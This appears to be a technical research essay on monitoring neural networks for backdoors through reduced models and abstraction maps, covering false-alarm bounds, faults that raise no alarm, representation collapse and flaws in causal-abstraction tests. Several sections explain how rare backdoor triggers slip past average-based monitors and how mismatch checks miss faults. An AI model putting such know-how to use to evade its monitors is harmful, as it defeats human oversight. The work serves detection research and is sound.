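An alarm proves much less. The controller may have made a bad choice, but a sensor may also be inaccurate, the water may behave in a way the model leaves out, or someone may be using the tank outside its intended conditions. The water level may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies, so a fallback controller takes over.

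This depends on a safety proof for the model, stated in variables that the monitor checks. Other variables, such as the water temperature, may change freely because neither the safety condition nor the checks depend on them. When we discard variables from a neural network, we usually don't know that they are irrelevant. A run without mismatches shows that the network followed the reduced model, but only conclusions about the reduced model's states apply to the network. For the vault, one of the reduced model's variables would have to represent whether the diamond is still there, and finding that variable is the original problem.

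Real systems also can't be expected to match a model exactly. Mitsch and Platzer found that a monitor for the idealised tank would switch to the fallback rather often, so they extended the model to allow for expected clock drift, sensor error and disturbances. The safety proof then has to cover the extended model.

A monitor for a network also needs a tolerance, and tolerated mismatches can add up. Suppose a network stores parity as a number, reads anything above 0.5 as a 1, and has a monitor that tolerates mismatches up to 0.05. If every 0 in the input raises the stored number by 0.03, no alarm sounds, but after 17 zeros the number has risen from 0 to 0.51 and the output is wrong. The monitor restarts from the network's true state at every step, so it never measures the total drift. Running the reduced model on its own from the beginning would reveal the drift. But the reduced model's ordinary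 errors can also grow from step to step, as they can with depth in a merged network, so this comparison may need a much looser threshold.

### An average over trusted data

For a trained network, the most we can usually get is an average. Suppose the average mismatch per step on trusted data is ε, and an alarm sounds when the mismatch reaches τ. Markov's inequality then limits false alarms:

share of trusted steps that raise an alarm ≤ ε/τ.

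If more than a fraction ε/τ of trusted steps raised an alarm, those steps alone would push the average mismatch above ε. With ε = 0.0001 and τ = 0.1, at most one trusted step in 1,000 raises an alarm, so a trusted run of 100 steps has at most a 10% chance of raising at least one.

Cheng and colleagues recommend a related rule, Chebyshev's inequality, to designers who would otherwise assume that neuron values follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, only 0.3% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, but it guarantees only that this share is at most 11%. To guarantee 0.3%, we would have to move the threshold to about 18 standard deviations, and we would miss many more anomalies.

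Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, because inputs that trigger a backdoor may be rare. If one input in 10,000 triggers a backdoor and the monitor flags every one, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for each genuine one.

The average mismatch puts no limit on how often the monitor misses a problem. If two networks have the same internal computations and outputs on all trusted inputs, but one has a backdoor, their average mismatches on those inputs are the same. We therefore can't use the average to determine which network has the backdoor or whether the monitor would detect it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves a related result about detecting inputs from new distributions. No theory of when a detector can learn this task holds for all distributions, so a guarantee needs assumptions about which ones can occur.

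In the parity machine, we can calculate how far the average mismatch is from the worst case. Suppose the input bits are fair and random. The counter reaches 1 only from 0, and only if the next bit is a 1, so in the long run it is at 1 half as often as at 0. Each later count is likewise half as frequent as the one before. The counter's times at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, so it is at 4 for 1/31 of the time. The next bit is a 1 half the time, so the average mismatch is 1/62 per step. If the fault needs n ones instead of five, the average is 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2).

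| Ones needed for the fault | Average mismatch per step | Expected faults in a million random bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/62 | 16,129 |
| 10 | 1/2,046 | 489 |
| 20 | about 1 in 2.1 million | 0.48 |
| 30 | about 1 in 2.1 billion | 0.0005 |

For 30 ones, the average is about 5 in 10 billion, and a test on a million random bits would almost certainly show no mismatch. But the fault occurs every time a 0 is followed by 30 ones, so anyone who knows this can trigger it at will. If we treat the random bits as trusted data, alarms at these faults even count as false alarms when we apply Markov's inequality, because we assume that everything the machine does on trusted data is normal.

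The average mismatch on trusted data limits the average mismatch in deployment only if the inputs are similar. If no string is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the trusted data, the average mismatch can be at most k times as large. When the trusted data are fair random bits, about one string in a billion starts with 30 ones. An attacker who always sends 30 ones first makes such strings about a billion times as likely, and the upper limit on the chance of a fault rises to 1. Jenner and colleagues are interested in backdoors for a similar reason, as a stand-in for failures that are very rare in training but must not happen even once in deployment.

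The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses Fermat's test for primes as an example. A number n passes if aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, for every a that shares no factor with n. All primes pass, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Below one million, there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers. The reduced model "n passes exactly when it is prime" is therefore right about almost all numbers, but it is always wrong about Carmichael numbers such as 561.

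### Faults that raise no alarm, or raise it late

The mismatch depends only on the input and on the mapped states before and after a step, so no other difference inside the network can change it. Suppose a memory error changes the parity machine's counter from 0 to 4. The parity p is unaffected, so the mismatch stays at zero. If the next bit is a 0, the counter resets, which erases the error. If it is a 1, the fault occurs after a single 1 instead of five, and an alarm sounds only then.

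A different design could have a fault that produces no mismatch. Suppose p flips correctly on every 1, but the machine outputs 1 − p whenever the counter is at 4. The map that keeps p now commutes at every step, so the monitor raises no alarm, but the output is wrong after four ones in a row. We would have to compare the outputs as well as the mapped states to catch this.

Physical systems have the same limitation when sensors measure only part of their state. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to such systems, where a monitor can detect a violation only through its physical effects.

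Sometimes the network itself discards the information that would distinguish an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They tried to detect the dogs by measuring how far their features were from those of the training classes. The detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. No abstraction map could recover a difference that the activations don't contain. The network may well process the dog just as it processes a cat, so by our definition the dog isn't a mechanistic anomaly. Finding no mismatch would then be correct, but it wouldn't show that the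 input was familiar.

Keeping more information in the reduced model would let it expose more kinds of mismatch, but irrelevant information can make detection worse. Li and colleagues found that, in larger networks, directions irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images made the unfamiliar ones harder to detect. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images worked poorly for others, and finding those directions required examples of the images to be detected.

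When the mismatch does reveal a fault, it appears only at the faulty step. After four ones, the parity machine is one bit away from an error, but the mismatch is still zero. Mitsch and Platzer faced a similar delay, because their step-by-step check may detect a deviation only after it has made the system unsafe. They therefore check each command before it reaches the valves, and also predict whether a disturbance could make the next state unsafe. The prediction requires a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, and we have no such limit for an unknown backdoor.

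The delay matters less if the mismatch appears in a middle layer of a feedforward network, because we can still withhold the output. A system that acts at every step needs a check between choosing an action and carrying it out. ARC suggests shutting a system down after an alarm and retraining it on the input that caused the alarm, but warns that in some settings even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic. The water tank avoids this problem because it has a verified fallback controller.

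A mismatch too small to raise an alarm can still change a decision. In the two-state linear system, a constant input of 1 brings the full system's output to 2.20 and the reduced model's to 2.00, a difference within the error bound of 0.2. If a valve opens when the output exceeds 2.1, it opens for the full system but stays shut for the reduced model. We can be sure the two decisions agree only if the reduced model's output differs from the threshold by more than the error bound. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so if each score may be off by up to β, the reduced model's top score must lead the next by more than 2β to guarantee the same choice. An attacker who can choose the input can look for one with a smaller lead.

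## Why do useless reductions also commute with the full system?

The commuting condition doesn't guarantee that the reduced model describes something worth monitoring, though we have assumed this so far. The condition requires only that the information the map keeps now, together with the next input, determines the information it keeps one step later. Many useless maps meet this requirement, and some commute better than any useful one.

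### Maps that never raise an alarm

The simplest useless map keeps the whole state. The reduced model is then a copy of the network, including any backdoors, so the mismatch is always zero and never triggers an alarm.

At the other extreme, a map can send every state to a single point. The reduced model then has only one state, so it never changes. Both routes end at that point whatever the network does, so this monitor never raises an alarm either.

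Another map of this kind keeps only the current layer number from a feedforward network's state. It commutes because the layers always run in the same order. The same reduced model fits every network of the same depth, whatever its weights.

We can also map each state to the output that the network will eventually give from there. This works whenever the network has its whole input from the start, because the current state then determines the output. One more step doesn't change where the run will end, so the reduced step leaves its state as it is:

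α(F(m)) = α(m) = G(α(m)).

For a classifier with ten classes, this reduced model has ten states and predicts every output perfectly, but it doesn't describe how the network reaches them. To compute the map at an early layer, we have to run the rest of the network, including any backdoor. In ARC's vault, a run with a theft and a run without one both map to "the cameras will show a diamond" from the first step on.

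### A table of known states

A lookup table has the opposite problem. It records every state from the trusted data along with its successor, and the monitor raises an alarm at any state that isn't in the table.

The parity machine is small enough for this to work. Trusted strings use eighteen combinations of state and bit, and once the table contains all of them, an alarm sounds only at the fifth consecutive 1. But a network's state is a long list of activations, and a new input almost never produces exactly the same list as an old one, so the monitor would flag nearly every new input, however ordinary. Even the parity machine has this problem if its state includes the unread bits. A table made from 10,000 strings of 30 bits would contain the starting states of only about one in 100,000 possible strings.

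We could instead map all unrecorded states to one extra state that always steps to itself. A network's run on a new input would then typically stay in that state throughout, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

### Keeping only the count

The map that keeps the parity machine's count q and drops the parity p also commutes on every input, as we saw with bisimulation, even though the count does not determine the output.

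| What the map keeps | Reduced states | Combinations on which it commutes | Alarm at the fifth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 20 of 20 | No |
| Nothing | 1 | 20 of 20 | No |
| The count q | 5 | 20 of 20 | No |
| The parity p | 2 | 18 of 20 | Yes |

All four maps commute perfectly on trusted strings, so commuting gives us no reason to choose one over another. The only map that exposes the fault has the worst score when all inputs are included.

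The fault depends on the count, since it occurs exactly when the machine reads a 1 at q = 4. Someone who already knew this could watch for that condition. A monitor that uses the mismatch would miss the fault, because the five-state model correctly predicts that the count will reset.

### Representation collapse

Researchers who train reduced models encounter the same problem. An encoder network is the abstraction map, and a predictor network is the reduced step. A natural training loss is the squared mismatch, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the encoding of the actual next state. *CF-JEPA* (2026) explains that in models that learn from images how a scene changes, the encoder can make this loss zero by mapping every image to the same vector, a failure called representation collapse.

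Bisimulation metrics should be less vulnerable, because their formula also compares rewards, and states with different rewards cannot be at distance zero. But when all rewards are equal, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the formula in any environment, because the distance between any two next-state distributions is then zero too. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images*, proved this for rewards that are always zero.

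Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had already shown in 2021 that when rewards are nearly equal, the metric places all states close together. If the reward term has weight 1 and the metric's discount is c, the distance between any two states is at most the largest difference in reward under the current policy, divided by 1 − c.

They also calculated the average distance when transitions are deterministic. Draw two states independently from those the agent visits in the long run, and let d̄ be their average distance and r̄ the average difference in their rewards. After one step, the two new states follow the same long-run distribution, so their average distance is again d̄. The formula then gives

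d̄ = r̄ + c d̄, so d̄ = r̄/(1 − c).

If an agent receives a reward of 1 on one step in 1,000 and nothing otherwise, r̄ is about 0.002. With c = 0.9, the average distance is about 0.02, although distances can be as large as 10. In a pole-balancing task with c = 0.5, the measured ratio of the two averages settled at the predicted value.

The danger is greatest early in training. An agent that has not yet found a reward receives the same reward everywhere, so training pushes all the encodings together. This makes it harder for the agent to learn to reach a reward.

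### Attempts to prevent collapse

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tried three changes to Deep Bisimulation for Control. To prevent collapse, they added a reward for reaching states that the agent predicts badly. They also trained a network to infer the agent's action from two successive encodings, which would be impossible if all encodings were the same. The third change, a limit on the length of the encodings, addresses the opposite failure, in which distances grow without limit because the learned model predicts impossible states.

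In one test, an agent earned reward for balancing a pole only within 1% of the usual range of angles. The original method did poorly, but with the length limit alone it did about as well as a standard method without a bisimulation metric. In another task, where a car had to climb a hill, scores stayed close to zero for every method without the added reward. The added reward worked only with the length limit, and predicting actions made learning faster and more stable.

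Liu and colleagues instead hid parts of the images and trained their network to predict the encodings of the complete images. On a task in which the agent swings up a pole and is rarely rewarded, their method scored 518 out of 1,000, compared with 103 for SimSR, an earlier bisimulation method. When rewards were frequent, the two methods scored 883 and 846. Collapse may therefore explain much of SimSR's low score, but rare rewards must also cause other difficulties, because four methods that don't use bisimulation scored between 0 and 112 on the task with rare rewards. Liu and colleagues also used a more powerful model of the environment, which may account for part of the gain.

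Researchers are still working on the problem. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists collapse and unlimited growth as weaknesses of Deep Bisimulation for Control. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider earlier fixes unstable. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, they replace the rewards in the formula with predicted rewards that include random noise. Two states then usually differ in predicted reward even in regions where the true reward is always zero, and they prove that the largest distance in such a region is above zero on average.

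This proof rules out collapse to a single point, but it doesn't show that the distances are informative. If the predictions average zero and the noise is equally strong everywhere, the formula puts every pair of states at the same distance, which is no more informative than a distance of zero. The predictions may become more useful once the agent has found some rewards, and the method outperformed recent alternatives on robot and maze tasks.

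### Representations that vary but omit what matters

Researchers now have several ways to rule out a constant encoder in models that learn from images. One popular method forces the encodings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) instead changes the loss so that the encoder has to help pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates. A constant encoder does no better than chance at this task, and as long as some encoder does better, some small change to the constant one lowers the loss.

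An encoder can pass these tests and still resemble the count-only map. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained a model on scenes with two balls. The free ball bounced around by itself, and the agent's ball moved only when the agent acted on it. The agent had to bring its ball to a target without hitting the free ball. The encodings were well spread out, so they had not collapsed. The distance between two encodings correlated with the difference in the free ball's position (0.40), but hardly at all with the difference in the position of the agent's ball (−0.0008).

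Like the count, the free ball moves by its own rule, so a model can predict it well and still omit what the agent needs. Zhu and colleagues improved planning by training a small extra network to recover the relevant objects' positions from the encodings. This requires someone to decide which objects are relevant.

A low training loss is not evidence that an encoder has avoided these failures. According to *UWM-JEPA* (2026), collapsed and healthy encoders can have nearly identical loss curves, so one should test whether the encodings predict a relevant quantity on new data. For the parity machine, the single point and the count would fail this test because neither predicts the parity, but the full copy would pass.

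### Requiring a small model that predicts the output

Jenner's *Research agenda* also requires the reduced model to be small and to help predict chosen aspects of the output. A preference for small models would by itself select the single point, and the full copy meets the prediction requirement because it predicts any output. Jenner thought that combining both requirements with commuting might be enough to rule out useless reductions.

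Jenner later proved that, among all commuting maps that keep some chosen information, exactly one keeps the least. We can find this map by starting with the chosen information and repeatedly adding whatever we need to predict it one step ahead.

For the parity machine, we start with the output p and end up keeping the whole count, as we did with partition refinement. The minimum is therefore the full machine with its ten states.

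The same thing happens whenever every detail of the state can eventually affect the chosen output, because exact commuting requires the reduction to preserve even small or rare effects on that output. Predicting the output of our two-state linear system exactly also requires both states. In a trained network, nearly every activation probably has some slight effect on the output, so the smallest reduction that predicts the output exactly is likely to be close to the whole computation.

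If the network has its whole input from the start and we care only about its final output, the smallest map is instead the eventual-output map. Any map that lets us work out the final output has to keep at least that much information, and this one keeps nothing else. If the parity machine's state includes the unread bits, the smallest model has two states. On the string 1 1 1 1 1, the map sends the starting state and every later state to 0, so the mismatch is zero at every step even though 0 is the wrong answer.

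Jenner concluded that being minimal in this sense is not enough, and suggested that the map itself should be simple to describe or compute. This would exclude the eventual-output map at early layers, where computing it takes most of the network. It would help less near the output, since the output scores are usually weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define a number that measures how much circuits can differ while fitting the same description under a permitted set of mappings. If the description is a full copy of the original circuit and only one mapping is allowed, only that circuit fits, so the number is zero. If the description has a single variable that holds the output and any mapping is allowed, every circuit with the right outputs fits, so the number is as large as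 it can be. A useful description presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, but the number does not determine where.

### Measuring the information lost

When commuting is only approximate, Jenner regards these requirements as competing goals. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, had already proposed a trade-off of this kind for causal models. They minimise

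commuting error + λ × information loss,

where λ sets the importance of the second term. To measure information loss, they try to reconstruct the full system's probability distribution from the reduced model, dividing each reduced state's probability evenly among the full states it stands for. The loss is the distance between this reconstruction and the true distribution.

Their example has three yes-or-no variables: environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer. In the full model, 24% of people smoke.

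| Reduced model | Commuting error | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | 0 | 0.37 |
| Smoking and cancer, with 80% smokers | 0 | 0.44 |
| The same, but with "yes" and "no" swapped in the map | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Smoking and cancer, with 20% smokers | 0 | 0.24 |

The model with 80% smokers describes the effect of smoking on cancer exactly, but the single point scores better than it for every positive λ. If λ is above about 3.7, even the map that turns smokers into non-smokers scores better than the single point. Correcting the share of smokers solves this problem, but a full copy has no error and no loss, so it still gets the best possible score unless we also penalise size.

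A later paper, *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023), compared four measures. All four are zero for a full copy, but only the commuting error is also zero for the single point. One simulation replaced part of a medical model with a reduced version to predict how often smokers have car accidents. The full model gave 77%, the version with the least information loss 68%, and the version with the smallest commuting error 34%. The version with the smallest commuting error was better at predicting a coarse health index, so the right measure depends on what the model is for.

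The parity machine shows why general information loss is the wrong measure for our purpose. On random bits, p is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the count. We can therefore recover the machine's long-run distribution exactly by dividing each count's probability evenly between the two parities, so the count-only map loses nothing by the 2022 measure. The parity map does lose information, because it divides probability evenly among five counts, although low counts are much more common. It also has the larger commuting error, so the trade-off favours the useless count-only map for every λ.

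Zennaro and colleagues say that a customised measure could give more weight to the important parts of a system. If we measure only the information lost about p, the count-only map loses all of it and the parity map loses none. On trusted strings, the parity map is also the smallest exact model that keeps p, so we get the specification we wanted. But for a network that receives its whole input at once, the eventual-output map also loses no information about the output, so we would have to restrict which maps are allowed as well.

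## Can a flexible enough mapping make any network match any algorithm?

Interpretability researchers also have to decide which maps to allow. They often want to show that a network uses a particular algorithm. Agreement between the two on ordinary runs is weak evidence for this, because a quantity can follow the network's state closely without affecting its output. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it also requires the network and the algorithm to agree after corresponding interventions.

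### Swapping values between runs

Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a network matches an algorithm. They first run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They then run it on the base again, but replace part of its internal state at a chosen point with the same part of the source's state and let the computation continue. They make the same swap in the algorithm, using the variable that this part supposedly holds. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

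The hypothesis for the parity machine is that p corresponds to the state of a correct parity counter. For example, if the base string is 1 0 1 and the source string is 1 1 0, then after two bits the base run is in state (1, 0) and the source run is in (0, 2). Copying the source's p into the base run at that point gives (0, 0). The last 1 then takes the machine to (1, 1), so it outputs 1 instead of 0. Swapping the correct counter's state changes its output in the same way. On trusted strings the accuracy is 100%, because the count q still comes from the base string and the machine never reads a 1 when q = 4.

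The opposite swap, which replaces the count and keeps p, reveals more. If only p matters, this swap should have no effect. But when the base is 0 0 0 0 1 and the source is 1 1 1 1 0, copying the source's count after four bits puts the machine in state (0, 4). The final 1 then fails to flip the parity, and the output is 0 instead of 1. Both strings are trusted, so the swap exposes the fault without an input containing five ones in a row. Standard tests would miss the fault because they swap only the parts of the state that the hypothesis assigns to a variable.

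### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom store a variable in its own separate neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible transformation of a layer's activations into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the algorithm's variables. To make a swap, they transform both runs' activations, copy the assigned coordinates from the source run to the base run, and transform the result back into activations.

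Distributed alignment search learns such a map. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researchers decide in advance how many coordinates each variable gets. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The original method uses rotations, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) likewise describes learning an orthogonal matrix that picks out a small subspace for a variable.

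One early success was on the hierarchical equality task, in which a network receives four objects and must determine whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers could not find the two equalities in any sets of neurons, but they found them after rotating a hidden layer. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, however, so in principle we could use any invertible map.

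### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If there is no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under all swaps of values that actual inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
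- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold well enough in practice.

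A tiny network shows how the proof works. It reads two bits, a and b, copies them into two hidden neurons, and outputs 1 if their sum is above 0.5, so it computes "a or b". The hypothesised algorithm first computes v, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. It then outputs (a XOR b) XOR v, where XOR gives 1 if its two bits differ. This also equals "a or b" on every input, but the network has no step that computes v.

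We build an alignment map for the hidden layer. The first new coordinate holds v, and the second holds a number from 0 to 3 that identifies the input. There are sixteen pairs of base and source. In ten of them both inputs have the same v, so swapping in the source's v changes nothing. The other six produce four new combinations of coordinates, and the map has to turn each one back into activations. We can choose any unused activations, so we choose ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

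| Base input | v after the swap | Algorithm's output | Activations we assign | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 |

The interchange intervention accuracy is now 100%, although v plays no part in how the network works. None of the four assigned activations occurs when the network reads two bits.

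The general proof does the same thing layer by layer. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so a single coordinate can encode the whole input and any earlier swaps. Each variable can then be computed from its own coordinate, while the spare coordinate preserves everything else. Swaps create only countably many new combinations. For each combination, some activations lead to the algorithm's answer. Because the network is continuous, all activations close enough to those do too, so there are uncountably many to choose from and an unused one always exists.

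Building such a map requires complete knowledge of the algorithm and of how the later layers respond. Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting.

### Maps that training can find

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the neurons as they are, the second was linear, and the third consisted of reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear.

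They first tested a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that solved the equality task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that computes both equalities became much worse in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop with linear maps may not mean that the network no longer holds the two equalities separately at that point. The most complex maps even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

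For one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing at the end, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would give. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on 1,000 swaps, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million swaps it fitted no more than 55%. A map of practical size was apparently too small to meet the theorem's requirements.

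They then turned to language models and a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the giver was named first or second.

The Pythia models ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task. None of the models could do the task with random weights, yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

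These matches are surprising because the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. If the base and the source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, whatever the map, so a network that gets that input wrong must fail the test. Random pairs of sentences presumably include few such cases, which would explain how a network that can't do the task can still get a perfect score.

### Parasite features

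Limiting the search to linear maps rules out the construction in the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can produce false matches too.

They begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Suppose we add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so the model's outputs stay the same. An alignment map can still use this neuron to make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural.

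We can follow this with two coordinates, the inert neuron and a direction the model uses to choose the verb, where positive values give a plural. We place "the man" at (−1, −0.2) and "the woman" at (1, −0.2), so both get a singular verb. We then rotate the coordinates by 45°, so that one new coordinate is an equal mixture of the two old ones. Copying this mixed coordinate from the woman's run into the man's adds (1, 1) to the man's activations, which become (0, 0.8), and the model now continues with "are". The swap has added half of the difference in the inert neuron to the direction that determines the verb.

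A parasite feature of this kind needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. The two directions don't have to be connected in the model's own computation. A general linear map can also amplify the difference by some factor k as it carries it from one direction to the other. Suppose that

- the two groups lie beyond δ and −δ in the separating direction, and each has a width of at most s,
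- activations in the steering direction are never larger than M, and the output is settled once they pass a threshold T on either side, and
- ordinary activations are at least g away from that threshold.

A swap between the groups moves the activations by more than 2δk in the steering direction. This always changes the output if 2δk is at least M + T. A swap within a group moves them by at most sk, which is harmless if it is less than g. A suitable k therefore exists whenever

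(M + T)/(2δ) < g/s.

The condition is easiest to meet when the groups are compact and far apart. Sutter and colleagues also proved a version for rotations, which needs stricter conditions because rotations cannot amplify. Both proofs require the network's ordinary outputs to agree with the algorithm, a condition the theorems don't list, because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing.

The first experiment deliberately breaks that condition. Sutter and colleagues looked for the rule "feminine subject, plural verb" in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their maps rotated the activations and then applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates. Swaps with these maps shifted the model strongly towards the verb that the false rule predicts, and more consistently than swaps with rotations alone. They found the same difference in a Qwen model, but in GPT-2 Medium rotations alone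 did about as well, possibly because the rotations had also picked out parasites. In practice nobody would accept this rule, because the model normally gives feminine singular subjects a singular verb.

Two-digit addition is a more worrying case. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right. The proposed algorithm is the one children learn, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. If we run the model on 27 + 64 and copy in the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in an earlier benchmark, but the slightly more flexible maps found one.

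Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to think that this success is spurious. They moved activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. When they repeated this for genuine subject-verb agreement, activations for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce the matching verb forms.

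They also deleted both coordinates, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drop is more than twice the usual variation from deleting random pairs of coordinates, and models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

In the most convincing test, Sutter and colleagues changed the algorithm so that the carry changes the answer by n instead of 10. They trained a map for every n from 1 to 9, and each map worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7, so these maps give no evidence of a real carry variable. The model may still have one, perhaps stored nonlinearly.

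### Restricting the maps

One defence of linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly stored information. Another is that the maps' accuracy rose with the language model's ability. The 2025 paper describes this case for linear maps as intuitive but cannot turn it into a formal argument. But some small recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss those variables.

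A similar dispute arose over probes, classifiers that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed controlling for what a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on how much complexity to allow.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter definition. The outputs after interventions must match, and each rule by which the algorithm computes a variable must also match a specified part of the network. This is close to our commuting condition, applied to each part separately. The paper leaves open how often real examples meet the stricter definition. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the maps may be, and a full copy of the network still passes, just as any circuit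 counts as an interpretation of itself for Sun and Toneva.

### Testing on new inputs

Another way to catch an overfitted map is to test it on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map for indirect object identification on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low.

Parasites can pass this test. In another experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences that used two adjectives to describe either entertainment or food. A linear map made the topic control the judgement. With nouns and adjectives that never appeared in training, swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. This is probably because the model really distinguishes food from entertainment, so the direction that separates them carries over to new words, even though its link to sentiment is artificial.

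In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the 2025 theorem but keep a permissive definition of implementation. They argue that even a strange map gives us real control over the network, because we can follow the algorithm to bring about any result it predicts and to change one variable while leaving the others alone.

They illustrate how permissive this is with a circuit for the equality task. It computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but never whether the second pair matches. Because the two computed results determine whether the second pair matches, there is a map under which the circuit implements the usual algorithm.

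They think the theorem undermines the inference that an algorithm explains a network because the network implements it. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would correctly answer new variants of a question, such as one with prices in a different currency.

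They also find it somewhat reassuring that the strange maps were hard to learn. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but training found nonlinear maps for other algorithms fairly easily, even in random networks.

The distinction between control and prediction seems right to us, but control is of little use to a monitor, which observes runs where nobody intervenes. In the two-bit network, we can control the output through v, but we learn nothing from v about how the network reaches its answers.

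### Surrogates with a fixed map

We can avoid much of this problem if we know in advance what the reduced model should keep. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, used this approach for a simulated epidemic. The full system is a grid of people, each susceptible, infected or recovered. The reduced state contains only the number of people in each group. They chose this map from full to reduced state by hand, because policymakers care about those totals. They trained the surrogate model together with a second map, which translates the simulator's settings into the surrogate's.

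A surrogate is useful for policy only if it also matches the simulator after an intervention such as a lockdown, which stops new infections for several steps. Dyer and colleagues trained three kinds of surrogate, with and without lockdowns in the training data. The table shows the surrogates' average squared errors on a common scale.

| Surrogate | Test includes lockdowns: trained with them | Trained without | Test has no lockdowns: trained with them | Trained without |
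|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Epidemic equations plus recurrent network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Epidemic equations | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |

The surrogates trained without lockdowns did best on ordinary runs and worst when the test included lockdowns. In one example, such a surrogate predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. Dyer and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on ordinary runs as minor. That description fits the first two surrogates, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled.

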